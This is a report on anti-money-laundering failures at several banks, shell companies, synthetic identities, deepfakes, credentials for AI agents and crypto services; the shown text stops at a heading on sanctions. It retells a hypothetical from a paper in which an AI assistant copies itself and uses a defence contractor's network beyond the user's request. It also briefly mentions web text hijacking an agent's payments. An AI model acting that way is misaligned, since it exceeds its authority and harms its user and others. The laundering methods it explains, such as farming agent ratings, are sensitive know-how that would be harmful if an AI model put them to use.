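Westpac paid a A$1.3 billion penalty and has since required its divisions to compare the number of international instructions they handle with the number of reports they file. This comparison could have exposed a 72% shortfall in reports without anyone judging whether any payment was suspicious.

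### NatWest and the gold dealer

Fowler Oldfield, a gold dealer, opened an account with NatWest in 2011. The company expected sales of about £15 million a year, and the bank understood that it would handle none of the company's cash. Over the next five years Fowler Oldfield deposited about £365 million, including about £264 million in cash. Cockerill (2021), the judge who sentenced the bank, said in *Regina (The Financial Conduct Authority) v National Westminster Bank Plc* that the cash deposits peaked at £1.8 million a day.

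NatWest's software recorded cash deposited at its cash centres as cheques. For most of the relationship, the software had no rules specifically for cheques, and at other times the bank had switched them off, in some cases because they produced too many alerts. The error also weakened the Security Blanket, a rule that gave more weight to cash and that nobody had reviewed or tuned between 2008 and 2016.

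In December 2013, a month after the large cash deposits began, Fowler Oldfield's risk rating in the bank's database changed from high to low. The bank never established exactly why, but the most likely cause was a project to improve customer data, which had reclassified the company from precious metals to wholesale metals and ores.

Some employees noticed what the software had missed. Staff at a cash centre in Washington, in north-east England, worried about the large numbers of Scottish banknotes and a musty smell that suggested long storage. A manager in Basingstoke called the activity the most suspicious he had seen. Other branches reported nothing, even though some deposits arrived in bin bags that tore under the weight.

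NatWest's staff and software raised 21 alerts about Fowler Oldfield between November 2013 and June 2016. Investigators had a target of closing alerts within 30 days, lacked access to important customer records, and relied too heavily on the relationship manager's explanations. Each dismissal also made a later alert less likely, because the software learned from past dismissals. NatWest filed no suspicion report about the company itself until police told the bank about their investigation.

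NatWest pleaded guilty, and the court fined it £264.8 million. It was the first bank to be criminally convicted under Britain's 2007 money laundering regulations. Unlike MoneyGram, NatWest had ignored warnings about an unprofitable customer. The bank lost a little money on the customer because an unpaid loan outweighed the fees.

### TD Bank's flat budget

TD Bank, the American arm of a Canadian group, knowingly excluded from its automated monitoring all domestic transfers through the automated clearing house, the network that carries many American wages and bills. It also excluded most cheques and several other payment types. From January 2018 to April 2024 this left 92% of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, unmonitored, according to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy*. The Department of Justice says the bank added no new monitoring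 scenarios between 2014 and 2022, even as it introduced new products.

TD executives called their budget rule the "flat cost paradigm". FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) reports that the head of anti-money-laundering work and the officer responsible for US compliance both listed working within this budget as an accomplishment in their annual self-assessments. Compliance spending stayed roughly flat from 2017 to 2019 while the bank's assets grew. The compliance department had fewer staff in 2022 than in 2020, although alerts were still increasing. FinCEN puts the bank's spending an order of magnitude below that of its peers. TD admitted the facts in its plea agreements but neither admitted nor denied FinCEN's other findings.

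Federal regulators and the bank's internal auditors had both raised concerns about its monitoring, according to ASIS International's *TD Bank Pled Guilty*.

FinCEN identified about $1.5 billion in suspicious transactions that the bank should have reported. That is less than 0.01% of the $18.3 trillion, although the two figures cover different periods. Most of the unmonitored money was probably wages, rent and other ordinary payments, but a bank that doesn't monitor most of its payments can't know how much suspicious activity it missed. In one investment fraud, TD processed more than 3,000 transactions worth over $300 million between 2018 and 2023. It began reporting them only after a law enforcement inquiry in 2021, and those first reports covered about 1% of the suspicious activity.

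TD agreed to pay US authorities a total of $3.1 billion, according to ABA Banking Journal (2024). The national bank supervisor, the OCC (2024), also capped the assets of TD's US business. A cap suits this kind of failure better than a fine because TD had saved money by not paying for the monitoring its growth required.

### What the four cases have in common

Each case only partly fits the pattern of banks opening fast new channels before the controls are ready and then holding down compliance spending as volumes rise.

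| | Commonwealth Bank | Westpac | NatWest | TD Bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel | Cash deposit machines | International transfers, many outside SWIFT | Cash centres and branches | Domestic transfers and cheques |
| Main fault | Missing code, blank data field | Transfers missing from reports | Cash recorded as cheques | Deliberate exclusion |
| Duration | Nearly 3 years | Nearly 5 years | Over 3½ years | Over 6 years |
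| Money involved | A$624.7m reported late | Over A$11bn reported late | £264m in cash deposits | $18.3tn unmonitored |
| Main warnings | AUSTRAC, police, own analysis | AUSTRAC, auditors, employees | Cash staff, National Crime Agency | Regulators, auditors |
| Compliance spending | Over A$400m by mid-2018 | A$632m from 2014 to 2020 | £700m authorised, 2010–2015 | Flat, 2017–2019 |
| Penalty | A$700m | A$1.3bn | £264.8m | $3.1bn |

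Commonwealth Bank fits the first part of the lesson best. TD's neglected channels were decades old, and nothing in the NatWest case suggests its cash centres were new. The second part describes TD well, but the other three banks spent hundreds of millions. The court in the Westpac case still found the bank's compliance work under-resourced, so a large total doesn't prove that a bank spent enough. Adding one code to Commonwealth Bank's search, however, would probably have cost very little.

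The failures in the first three cases were all silent. Customers complain when a bank's website shows an error message, but when monitoring stops, nobody outside the bank notices, and the analysts have fewer alerts to read. Commonwealth Bank took about five months to fix an error message that customers were seeing, and that fix caused a reporting fault that lasted almost three years.

### New labels for AI agents' payments

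Banks and platforms will add new codes for payments started by AI agents, new account types for the money they spend, and new data fields for their mandates. Each addition has to reach every rule, report and sanctions filter that needs it. Commonwealth Bank's reporting broke because of a new label. Labelling AI agents' payments is still sensible, because a bank can't treat the agents differently without knowing which payments are theirs.

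The control Westpac adopted would work better on AI agents than it does on people using cash. An AI agent's payments are digital from the start, so a bank can automatically compare the number of payments that settled with the number its monitoring system examined. It can also send harmless test payments that ought to raise an alert and check that they do. Neither method requires the bank to understand what an AI agent is doing.

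TD's failure is harder to prevent with technology because somebody has to pay for the monitoring. If AI agents greatly increased the number of tiny payments, banks with flat monitoring budgets would be even more likely to stop checking them. But software makes each check cheap, so banks would have less excuse than TD had with paper cheques.

### Baselines learned from people

*Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* (Pape, June 2026) reported that two industry leaders thought banks' fraud and identity controls were not built for software acting as the customer. This is opinion, but simple arithmetic shows how a baseline can be wrong.

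Suppose the tile importer averages 4 payments a day, with a standard deviation (a measure of how much the daily number varies) of 2. The bank raises an alert when the importer makes more than 10 payments in a day, which is more than three standard deviations above average.

The importer then gives its AI agent permission to buy freight data, and the agent makes about 300 small payments a day, many of them at three in the morning. The account triggers an alert every day. An analyst finds that the purchases are lawful and dismisses the alerts, and the software's baseline gradually rises to about 300 payments a day. If the new standard deviation is 60, the next alert comes only above 480 payments.

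If somebody then hijacks the AI agent, it could send a criminal 100 extra payments on an average day without crossing the new limit. Before the importer started using the agent, 100 payments would have exceeded the limit many times over. The analyst was correct to dismiss the earlier alerts, but dismissing them made this theft harder to detect. Something similar happened at NatWest, although the analysts there should not have dismissed the alerts.

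A bank can avoid this by keeping separate baselines for the importer and its AI agent. The importer's limit stays at 10, and the bank can judge the AI agent by whether its sellers, prices and purposes change. A hundred payments to an unfamiliar seller would then stand out even if the daily total didn't. This works only if the AI agent doesn't log in as the importer.

Thousands of customers may also use AI agents built on the same model, so an update to the model could change how all of them pay on the same day. The bank would get a flood of alerts and might switch off the rule that triggered them, as NatWest did with its cheque rules. Network analysis would also get noisier, because AI agents for thousands of unrelated customers may buy from the same few data sellers.

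### The Horizon Scan

Criminals could also use AI to make their payments look normal. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) considered this in its 2025 Horizon Scan, *Artificial Intelligence and Deepfakes*, which sets out four scenarios. The report grew out of discussions with law enforcement agencies and other experts in June 2025.

In the first, AI systems produce false invoices and other documents to make payments that hide fraud proceeds look like ordinary business. In the second, a professional launderer builds AI agents that shop, gamble and make many tiny transfers, timing them for when detection is least likely. In the third, AI agents launder millions of dollars a month by moving money through hundreds of straw account holders, people who lend their names to accounts, and then through gaming and gambling sites. The scheme uses deepfakes, realistic fake images or video, to pass identity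 checks. In the fourth, a specialist in evading sanctions uses AI to search laws and company structures for the countries with the weakest controls, then rank the best routes.

FATF says several of the scenarios draw on real cases but doesn't say which. The third has the most specific detail, so it may be one of them.

The scan warns, more speculatively, that future launderers could train models on large sets of normal transactions, some of them stolen, and generate payments that statistically resemble a payroll or a series of trade payments. A later passage describes criminals as already able to do this. FATF gives no measurements for either version, so it is safer to treat such imitation as a forecast. The scan also presents fully automated laundering by AI agents as a potential risk, and calls human-like general AI "still theoretical".

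A launderer who imitates an ordinary customer perfectly can move only as much money as that customer would. If a typical account receives $4,000 a month, laundering $1 million a month takes 250 accounts. AI agents could easily run that many, but somebody still has to get the accounts past identity checks, and the money has to come together again somewhere. Network analysis, one of the defences FATF suggests, is meant to find where the money comes together.

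The four bank cases also suggest that criminals may not need to imitate normal customers. Fowler Oldfield's deposits looked nothing like a normal customer's, yet they continued for more than two and a half years. The first penalty against a bank or platform for poor monitoring of AI agents' payments will therefore probably concern payments that its software never examined properly, because of a missing code, a wrong category or a deliberate exclusion. This prediction will be wrong if the software worked as designed and the criminals got past it by imitating normal customers.

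### Fuller logs and AI that reads alerts

AI could also make monitoring much better than it was at these four banks. An AI agent can record its instructions, the sellers it compared and its reason for choosing one. NatWest's investigators had to rely on a relationship manager's account of why a gold dealer suddenly had so much cash. An investigator with the log from the importer's AI agent could check for herself why the agent paid an unfamiliar seller.

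Logs would help most when the principal is honest and somebody has hijacked the AI agent, or when the agent has committed an offence that nobody asked for. A criminal principal can fabricate a log as easily as the invoices in FATF's first scenario, unless a platform or another independent party keeps the original. That party also has to preserve it. Westpac lost records of where the money in 3.5 million incoming transfers came from, because of back-up failures and faulty settings.

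Compliance staff can use AI agents as well. Axelsen, Licht and Damsgaard (2025), in *Agentic AI for Financial Crime Compliance*, built a prototype with a Danish financial technology start-up over eight weeks. They ran their scoring rules on 816,227 transactions in NFTs (unique digital tokens) from gaming collections on the marketplace OpenSea. The rules produced about 3.06 million alerts, partly because a single trade could trigger several. At ten minutes per alert, reading them all would occupy about 280 analysts for a year.

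In the prototype, fixed rules handle checks with definite answers, while AI agents investigate alerts, write up cases and record a reason for each decision. In one case, the system flagged a new wallet for possible wash trading or market manipulation because it had repeatedly traded back and forth with the same seller at around $60 to $65, below the threshold for an identity check. A human analyst might have dismissed each trade as too small to matter.

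The alerts came from scoring rules, not confirmed crimes, so a well-organised case file doesn't show that the AI reached the right conclusion. FATF describes a real detection that is more persuasive, though it is only one case. A financial institution asked a suspicious company for photographs of its premises, and image analysis found that the background closely resembled a counterfeit document from an earlier high-risk customer.

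AI of this kind might well have helped NatWest, where warnings existed but investigators failed to connect them. It could also have reduced TD's backlogs. But it couldn't have read alerts that Commonwealth Bank's software never raised, or found suspicious cheques among those TD didn't monitor. In those cases, AI would be more useful for checking the monitoring system itself, for example by looking for transaction codes that no rule covers.

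Faster reading would also lead to more reports to the authorities. Axelsen and colleagues note that Danish firms filed more than 80,000 suspicion reports in 2023 and that fewer than half received any follow-up.

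## Invented customers and hidden owners, 2012 to 2026

NatWest misread Fowler Oldfield's deposits, but the gold dealer was a real company that police could raid. A bank is worse off if its customer is invented, or is a company whose real owner the bank doesn't know, because every later control then relies on false information about the customer.

### Shopping for an anonymous company

A shell company has no real business, but it can own property and hold a bank account. Anyone can buy one online within days for a few hundred to a few thousand dollars. Under international standards, somebody must be able to trace the company to its beneficial owner, so the firm that sells it should ask for identification. For years nobody knew how many firms asked, because evaluators mostly read countries' laws rather than checking what firms did.

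The political scientists Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as customers of company-formation firms. *Global Shell Games* reports on the more than 7,400 emails they sent to over 3,700 firms in 182 countries. In a 2014 post on the Global Anticorruption Blog, also titled *Global Shell Games*, Sharman explained that the team wrote under 21 fictitious identities.

Each invented customer was a consultant who wanted to limit his legal liability, pay less tax and keep his affairs confidential. He asked what a company would cost and which identity documents he had to send. The researchers randomly varied his nationality and parts of the text so they could attribute differences in the replies to the customer's apparent risk. They wrote to each firm twice and waited at least three months in between to avoid detection. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022)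 describes this design and a second round in 2020 and 2021.

In 48% of their first-round replies, firms did not ask for proper identification, and in 22% they did not ask for any identity documents. They did not ask riskier customers more questions. Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2014) found in *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* that offering to pay extra made firms less likely to follow the rules. Firms replied less often to customers who looked like a corruption risk, but they also followed the rules less often with them. Mentioning international law had no significant effect.

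In *Anonymous shell companies*, Allred, Findley and colleagues used data from 1,639 firms in 176 countries and found significantly lower compliance in OECD countries than in developing ones. Almost half of the firms in the original pool were American, and American law did not require them to identify the owner, so the overall figures partly reflect that gap in American law.

Tighter laws may have helped in offshore financial centres, which had come under heavy pressure to reform and complied better than onshore countries in the first round. But a decade of stricter rules worldwide does not seem to have improved compliance, and Findley, Gullo and colleagues concluded from the second round that it may even have fallen.

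### Shopping for a bank account

The researchers then approached about 5,000 banks and 7,000 intermediaries that help companies open accounts, this time using real companies. ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021) describes 12 of these companies. Those from Papua New Guinea and Bangladesh were meant to suggest corruption, those from the British Virgin Islands and the Seychelles to suggest tax evasion, and a trust and a company from Pakistan to suggest terrorist financing. Companies from Australia and New Zealand were the low-risk comparison.

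Some emails mentioned the rules on identifying owners or the penalties for breaking them. Others said the owner would not reveal his identity because secrecy was important. The stated size of the company's business ranged from $500,000 to $30 million.

Banks are supposed to check risky customers more carefully than safe ones. *Banking bad?* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2024) found that banks barely distinguished between the two, if at all. Offering banks sixty times as much business did not change their behaviour either, so simple greed is a poor explanation. The paper suggests that banks may be following routines, or "organizational scripts", that leave little room for judgment.

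*Behavioral Institutionalism* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2021), an earlier draft, reports 3,532 replies to 15,563 approaches, or 22.7%. Banks refused more often when the customer demanded secrecy or the company came from Pakistan, but those that didn't refuse were no more likely to ask for proof of who owned the company. This was a surprise, because the 116 scholars the team had asked to forecast the results expected banks to react strongly to risk.

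About a third of the replies that asked for identity documents did not require the owner's. Documents from the research assistant who wrote the email, and who didn't own the company, would have been enough. A launderer can hire a representative with a genuine passport, and the bank will then carefully verify the representative instead of the owner.

These results concern what banks said in emails, and a bank might have asked harder questions before opening an account. The low response rate is less of a problem than it looks, because about 75% of the banks had also ignored a harmless test message, which suggests that most weren't quietly screening out risky customers.

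A platform that admits AI agents will rely on scripts even more than a bank does, since software will handle most applications. This could help if the software requires proof that the named principal controls the AI agent, because every applicant will then have to provide it. But if nobody writes that step into the software, all applicants will get through without such proof.

### Inventing a person

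A synthetic identity is an invented person built from real and false details, typically a genuine Social Security number with a made-up name and date of birth. Children's numbers are useful to fraudsters because most children won't apply for credit for years.

American lenders judge applicants largely by their credit files, the records of past borrowing that credit bureaus keep. An invented person starts without a file, so the first lender usually rejects the application. But the application can cause a bureau to open a file in the invented name. The fraudster then gets a small loan or card and repays it on time, or pays someone with good credit to add the invented person to an existing card. After a year or two, the file looks like a careful borrower's, and the fraudster borrows as much as possible and disappears.

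A person whose identity is stolen eventually sees a strange bill and complains. When the identity is invented, the bills go to an address the fraudster controls and nobody by that name exists to object, so the lender may never receive a complaint like the ones MoneyGram ignored. The lender sees a customer who paid reliably and then stopped, and may write off the loan as an ordinary bad debt.

In February 2013 federal prosecutors in New Jersey charged 18 people over a scheme that used more than 7,000 invented people. The group collected the invented people's mail at over 1,800 addresses, gave credit bureaus false information about their creditworthiness, and obtained more than 25,000 credit cards in their names. It ran up charges on the cards at sham companies it had set up with card terminals. Confirmed losses exceeded $200 million, about $29,000 for each invented person.

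In a 2019 white paper, the Federal Reserve identified a change in how Social Security numbers were assigned as one cause of the problem. Until June 2011, a number roughly indicated where and when the government had issued it, so a lender could become suspicious if a 45-year-old applicant had a number from 2005. The government then began assigning numbers at random, partly to protect people's privacy, and lenders lost that clue.

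Congress responded in 2018 by ordering the Social Security Administration to build an electronic checking service, which opened to a first group of firms in 2020. With the applicant's consent, a bank can use it to check whether a name, date of birth and Social Security number match the government's records and whether the number's holder has died.

This works well against a child's number paired with an invented name. It doesn't show that the applicant is the person in the records, so a fraudster can still pass with a real person's complete details. The service pushes criminals from inventing people towards impersonating real ones, which is easier to discover because the victim can notice and complain.

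Nobody knows how much synthetic identities cost. The Federal Reserve's paper cited an estimate of $6 billion in lenders' losses for 2016. The Federal Reserve Bank of Boston later cited more than $35 billion for 2023. The credit bureau TransUnion put lenders' exposure to suspected synthetic identities at $3.3 billion at the end of 2024, counting only car loans, credit cards, store cards and unsecured personal loans. These figures measure different things, and several come from companies that sell fraud detection. Even so, the tenfold gap suggests that this crime is hard to count because it looks like bad debt.

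### Fake faces at account opening

When a customer opens an account on a phone, the bank usually asks for a photo of an identity document and a short video of their face. Software compares the two and looks for signs that the face belongs to a live person. In the past, a fraudster with 50 invented customers needed 50 plausible documents and people willing to appear on camera.

Generative AI removes much of that work. In early 2024 the news site 404 Media paid a website $15 for a fake identity card image and used it to pass a crypto exchange's identity checks. Around the same time, Hong Kong police described a group that had used eight lost identity cards to apply for 90 loans and 54 bank accounts. The group had used deepfakes of the people on the cards to pass facial recognition checks at least 20 times.

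In November 2024 FinCEN warned banks that their suspicious activity reports increasingly described suspected deepfakes. One of the warning signs it listed was a customer using a webcam plug-in during a live identity check, because software can feed the bank fake video as if it came from a camera.

Most modern passports allow a better check because they contain a chip with data that the issuing government has signed cryptographically. A phone can read the chip, and generating a better picture doesn't help a fraudster produce a valid signature for an invented person. The bank still has to match the customer's face to the photo on the chip, and many customers don't have a passport.

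The labour needed to run the New Jersey scheme limited its size. AI agents could fill in the forms, answer the bank's emails and make the small repayments on time for years. They would still need genuine numbers, addresses and accounts, so banks should check more carefully the things that AI cannot generate.

### The American ownership register

Governments can also keep their own list of who owns each company. Congress required one in the Corporate Transparency Act, which it passed over a presidential veto on January 1, 2021. Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026) describes what happened next.

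A rule requiring tens of millions of companies to report their owners to FinCEN took effect in January 2024. Federal courts in Texas issued orders blocking it nationwide in late 2024 and early 2025. The Supreme Court lifted one of these orders in January 2025, but a second kept the rule on hold until February 18. Less than two weeks later, the Treasury announced that it would stop enforcing the rule against American companies and their owners.

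FinCEN made the exemption permanent in August 2026. Only foreign companies registered to do business in the United States may still have to report, and they need to name only owners who aren't American. FinCEN also plans to delete, where practicable, the information it would not have collected under the new rule. The government abandoned most of the register even though it had successfully defended the law, which a federal appeals court upheld in December 2025.

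The main objection was the burden on small businesses. FinCEN had estimated that a simple company would spend about $85 on its first report, which adds up to billions of dollars across the country, mostly for honest firms such as the tile importer. Supporters answered that investigators lose months tracing shell companies. The 2026 international evaluation of the United States covers the same gap in ownership information.

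Sanneh (2026) reports in *Beneficial ownership regime's demise removes tool for banks* that banks had hoped to use the register for their own checks. Banks must still ask company customers who owns them, but since February 2026 they need to ask only when a customer opens its first account, when new facts cast doubt on earlier answers, or when the bank's own risk procedures require it.

The register would have helped banks less than they hoped, because FinCEN did not verify what companies reported. Britain's company register also lacked checks. To expose this, a businessman named Kevin Brewer registered a company in 2013 with Vince Cable, the minister responsible for company law, as a director without his knowledge. In 2018 Brewer became the first person British authorities successfully prosecuted for false company information. In the same year the campaign group Global Witness found about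 4,000 registered owners under the age of two.

Britain began requiring company directors and owners to verify their identities in November 2025. This stops someone from registering a baby or an unsuspecting minister as a director or owner, but a real adult can still accept $500 to pose as the owner.

### Know Your Agent, check by check

Anyone who can run an AI agent can run a thousand copies of it. Copies working for one known principal are still one customer, so running many of them isn't necessarily a problem. It becomes a problem if a bank, platform or seller treats each copy as a separate customer.

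The proposed Know Your Agent checks would tie each AI agent to a verified principal and to the limits of its authority. Gordon (2026) reports in *'Know your agent'* that Zhuoqun Bian of Ant Digital Technologies, speaking at a conference in September, reduced the checks to three questions: who the AI agent is, who it belongs to and who authorised it. In practice, the checks involve more questions than these three.

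| Check | Likely evidence | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Which AI agent is this? | A signature made with its secret key | Somebody has stolen or shared the key |
| Who operates it? | A registry entry naming a company | The company is a shell |
| Who is the principal? | A link to a customer whom some firm has verified | The customer is invented or a stand-in |
| What may it do? | A mandate | Someone has hijacked the AI agent, which stays within its limits |
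| Is the permission still valid? | A list of cancelled credentials | The list is out of date |
| How has it behaved? | Past payments and ratings | Its owner's other AI agents supplied them |

When the tile importer's AI agent tries to buy freight data, software can run most of these checks in well under a second, but the seller has to trust that a bank or platform has already verified the importer.

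Large payment companies are now working on how to share such checks. On September 6, 2026, Ant International, Mastercard and Visa announced a project to let card networks, digital wallets and marketplaces recognise each other's trusted AI agents, through an industry platform convened by Singapore's central bank. Shared recognition would spare the importer from proving its identity to every seller. It could also recreate correspondent banking's weakness, because one careless member could admit invented principals whom all the others would then trust.

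Ratings are the check most like a credit file, and criminals could build them in a similar way. Suppose someone runs 1,000 AI agents, and each makes 200 purchases of 14 cents from the others. The purchases total $28,000, but the money never leaves the owner's control. If each payment costs a tenth of a cent in fees, the owner spends $200 to give all the agents spotless histories. The New Jersey group needed sham companies and false reports to create such histories for 7,000 people. A registry's operator can guard against this by counting only ratings from buyers with verified principals, which again depends on the identity check.

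Gong points out that an AI agent may rely on a model, a data provider, a wallet operator and other AI agents, which different companies may control. If a developer replaces the model but keeps the key, the seller sees the same credential even though the software may be quite different.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that current protocols can show that an AI agent exists and had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. It proposes an independent registry that ties every AI system to at least one identified "legal person". But a company is also a legal person, so unless the registry identifies the company's owners too, a launderer could register a thousand AI agents to a shell company. The United States has just stopped collecting the names of such companies' owners.

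### Thin and thick identity

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) separates two questions that Know Your Agent tends to mix. It begins with a story set in 2030, in which a user lets an AI assistant improve a slow internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and brings in AI agents built on other companies' models. Three months later the FBI comes to the user's home, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. The logs contain the name of an AI agent that nobody claims, and some of the other agents no longer exist.

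Thin identity means knowing which human is behind an act. This lets a court ask whether a user or developer did something wrong. Arbel and colleagues compare thin identity to the checks banks run on their customers.

Arbel and colleagues use "thick identity" to mean knowing which AI acted, where an AI is a unit that lasts over time and pursues a consistent set of goals. It might be a single copy of a model or a group of cooperating copies from several developers. They think the law will need thick identity because people can't supervise everything their AI agents do. If an agent pursues goals of its own, the law could deter it by taking away resources it needs, but only if the penalty falls on the right agent.

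One proposal is a new kind of company, the "A-corp", which humans would own and AI agents would run. It could hold property, sign contracts and be sued. The law would require it to disclose its owners, who would have to be identifiable humans.

An A-corp would act through a secret cryptographic key. The AI agent in charge could use the key to issue narrower permissions, such as letting one copy inspect a network and another spend up to $100. A bank would check that the permission was genuine and covered the payment, without having to decide whether the AI agent was the same one as the day before. If something went wrong, investigators could follow the permissions back to the A-corp and then to its owner.

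That handles thin identity, provided somebody has checked the owner. The solution to thick identity is more speculative. AI agents need money and computing power for almost any goal, and the A-corp would hold both, so the agents in charge would have a reason to share control only with agents that have the same goals. A-corps that chose badly would lose their money and close, and the survivors would behave like single agents with stable goals.

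This argument is weakest for money laundering. A legitimate A-corp with $1 million in assets has something to lose if it breaks the law. A launderer wants money to pass through an A-corp quickly and would leave almost nothing in it. If a court shuts it down, the owner opens another. Arbel and colleagues also favour limited liability, which would normally cap the owner's loss at the value of the stake, although courts could reach further in some cases. They are open to stricter rules. They mention the legal scholar Lynn LoPucki, who wanted to ban companies run by algorithms because he thought criminals would benefit most.

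Hijacking is also awkward for the A-corp, because anything an AI agent did with a valid permission would count as the A-corp's own act. That gives the bank certainty, but the importer's A-corp would be responsible if text planted on a web page made its AI agent pay a thief.

### What a credential proves

Enforcement history mostly supports the prediction that a credential for an AI agent will prove that someone registered the agent, but not that its principal is real. Brewer's company had a valid registration, the invented people in New Jersey had credit files, and many banks would have accepted a genuine passport from somebody who didn't own the company. In each case, one organisation relied on a record without knowing how carefully another had checked the facts behind it.

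But the prediction is too pessimistic about invented people. A registry could require the principal to sign with a government-issued digital identity. EU countries must offer their residents a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026, and a criminal can't create 7,000 wallets with an image generator. If registries require such proof, most registered principals will be real people.

A verified person may still not be the one who controls the AI agent. A student who lends her digital identity to a stranger for $200 passes every check, as does a professional director who represents hundreds of companies without knowing who owns them. The narrower prediction is therefore that strong credentials will largely prevent invented principals but do much less about hidden ones. A registry can make hiding harder by limiting how many agents one person may register without further questions, and by checking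 whether the money that funds them comes from that person's own account.

Researchers could test this as Findley and colleagues tested banks, by having a representative who doesn't own the company behind the application apply to every registry and platform that issues credentials for AI agents. If they do this before the end of 2029, at least a third of those that issue a credential will probably do so without evidence of the real owner's identity. A much lower share would show that the registries had learned from the banks' mistakes.

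### Privacy, cost and exclusion

A credential that identifies the principal to every seller would make the principal easy to track. An A-corp would show the same number in every transaction and would have to disclose its owners. If sellers could look up those owners, they could combine their records of the same person's purchases. In 2022 the EU's highest court struck down a rule that gave the general public access to company ownership registers, because the rule interfered too much with owners' privacy.

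Registries can avoid most of this. The issuer could keep the principal's name and give each seller a different number, then reveal the name only when the law requires it. Investigators could still trace a payment, but a data broker couldn't compile a customer's history. However, sellers also couldn't tell when 50 of their buyers had the same principal. The issuer would have to look for that, and would need the sellers' records to do it.

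The cost depends on how often the registry checks the same principal. Suppose verifying a principal costs $2 and the importer's assistant hires 300 new sub-agents a month. Checking the importer again for each sub-agent would cost $600 a month, while checking it once and letting its sub-agents inherit the result would cost $2. The registry should therefore verify principals, and signatures for the agents below them should be automatic.

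A threshold could exempt small users from checks. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed one for companies that rent out computing power, which would check only customers who use enough to train very advanced AI models. Cloud companies already measure each customer's use for billing. A spending threshold for AI agents would be easier to evade, because a principal could divide the spending among agent copies that no registry has linked.

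Strict checks also exclude honest people. Roughly 800 million people have no official proof of identity, according to the World Bank. Recent immigrants and young adults often have short credit histories, as invented people do, so software that looks for synthetic identities can mistake them for fakes. Small developers face a different obstacle, because large payment companies may both offer their own AI agents and decide which agents count as trusted. If honest users can't get a credential, some will turn to self-held wallets that don't require one, and sellers that accept payments from those wallets will find it harder to tell honest users from criminals.

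## Crypto services and software without an operator, 2013 to 2026

Self-held wallets need no credential because a blockchain accepts any payment with a valid signature, whether a person or a program produced it. Regulators faced this problem with people long before AI agents could make payments. They usually responded by finding a company close to the payment and giving it the duties of a bank. This worked against Liberty Reserve and eventually against Binance, but much less well against Tornado Cash, which was software that nobody could switch off.

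### Liberty Reserve and the 2013 guidance

Liberty Reserve, a company in Costa Rica, ran a digital currency that existed only on its own computers. Customers had to give a name and address, but the company didn't check them. An undercover US investigator opened an account as "Joe Bogus" of "123 Fake Main Street". The company would also hide the sender's account number for an extra 75 cents per transfer.

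Liberty Reserve also refused to take deposits directly. Customers bought its currency from separate businesses called exchangers, many of them unlicensed, so the company had no bank records that could identify anybody.

In May 2013 prosecutors in New York accused the company of laundering $6 billion. Spanish police arrested its founder, Arthur Budovsky. US authorities seized its web address, and the currency stopped working. Budovsky later pleaded guilty and received a 20-year sentence.

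Two months before the arrests, FinCEN had published guidance that counted exchangers and administrators of digital currencies as money transmitters, but not users. Administrators are the companies that issue a currency and can withdraw it. If the tile importer buys tokens to pay for freight data, it is a user and has no anti-money-laundering duties, but the business that sells it the tokens is an obliged firm.

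In further guidance in 2019, FinCEN applied the same test of control to wallet providers. It also distinguished between running a mixer, which blends many people's crypto so that outsiders can't match deposits to withdrawals, and writing the software for one.

All of this relies on people needing to exchange crypto for ordinary money sooner or later, and on the exchanges doing their job.

### Binance

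Binance, which Changpeng Zhao founded in 2017, grew into the world's largest crypto exchange without doing that job. Until 2021, a customer could open an account with only an email address and withdraw up to two bitcoin a day, worth over $100,000 in the spring of that year.

Binance admitted that its executives knew it had many American customers, which made it subject to US law. In 2019 it announced that it would block Americans, but it helped its most valuable ones stay by hiding their locations. Executives also knew that its software would match American traders with customers in Iran, and between 2018 and 2022 it did so in trades worth at least $898 million. One compliance employee joked in a message that Binance should advertise to people who found drug money hard to launder.

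FinCEN found that Binance, which had never sent it a suspicious activity report, had failed to report well over 100,000 suspicious transactions, some involving ransomware and terrorist groups.

In November 2023 Binance pleaded guilty and agreed to pay about $4.3 billion to the Justice Department. It also agreed to let outside monitoring firms inspect its controls and report to the government, for three years under the plea and five under its settlement with FinCEN. Zhao, its chief executive, also pleaded guilty, resigned and served four months in prison.

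The government has since softened its stance. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Binance was close to a deal with the Justice Department to end its monitoring early, and the following month President Trump pardoned Zhao but not the company.

Binance let customers open accounts with only an email address. This practice would be even riskier with AI agents, which could open a thousand such accounts, each with its own withdrawal limit.

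### How Tornado Cash worked

Ethereum, a large public blockchain, can store programs called smart contracts that hold crypto and pay it out when someone meets their conditions. Tornado Cash, launched in 2019, was a set of these contracts. Anyone can follow payments on Ethereum from one address to the next, but Tornado Cash hid the link between the address that deposited crypto and the address that withdrew it.

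A user sent a fixed amount, such as 10 ether (Ethereum's token), to a contract along with a scrambled version of a secret number. Other users deposited the same amount in the same contract. To withdraw the money later, the first user gave the contract a new address and a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation showing that they knew the secret behind one of the deposits without revealing which one. The contract checked the proof and confirmed that nobody had used that secret before, then sent 10 ether to the new address.

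If the pool held 500 deposits, an outsider with no other clues had a 1 in 500 chance of guessing which one had funded a given withdrawal. Deposits had to be in fixed amounts, because a deposit of 13.72 ether followed by a withdrawal of 13.72 ether would have been easy to match.

A new address has no ether to pay Ethereum's transaction fee, and sending it some from an old address would link the two. Relayers solved this by submitting withdrawals for users and taking a cut of each one. According to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026), court documents showed that one relayer in 2022 was Chainalysis, a blockchain-tracing company that later helped the government build its case against one of Tornado Cash's founders.

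In 2020 the founders gave up their power to change the pools, and after that they could not stop a withdrawal or return a deposit. They had never had a list of customers to hand over.

### Sanctions on code

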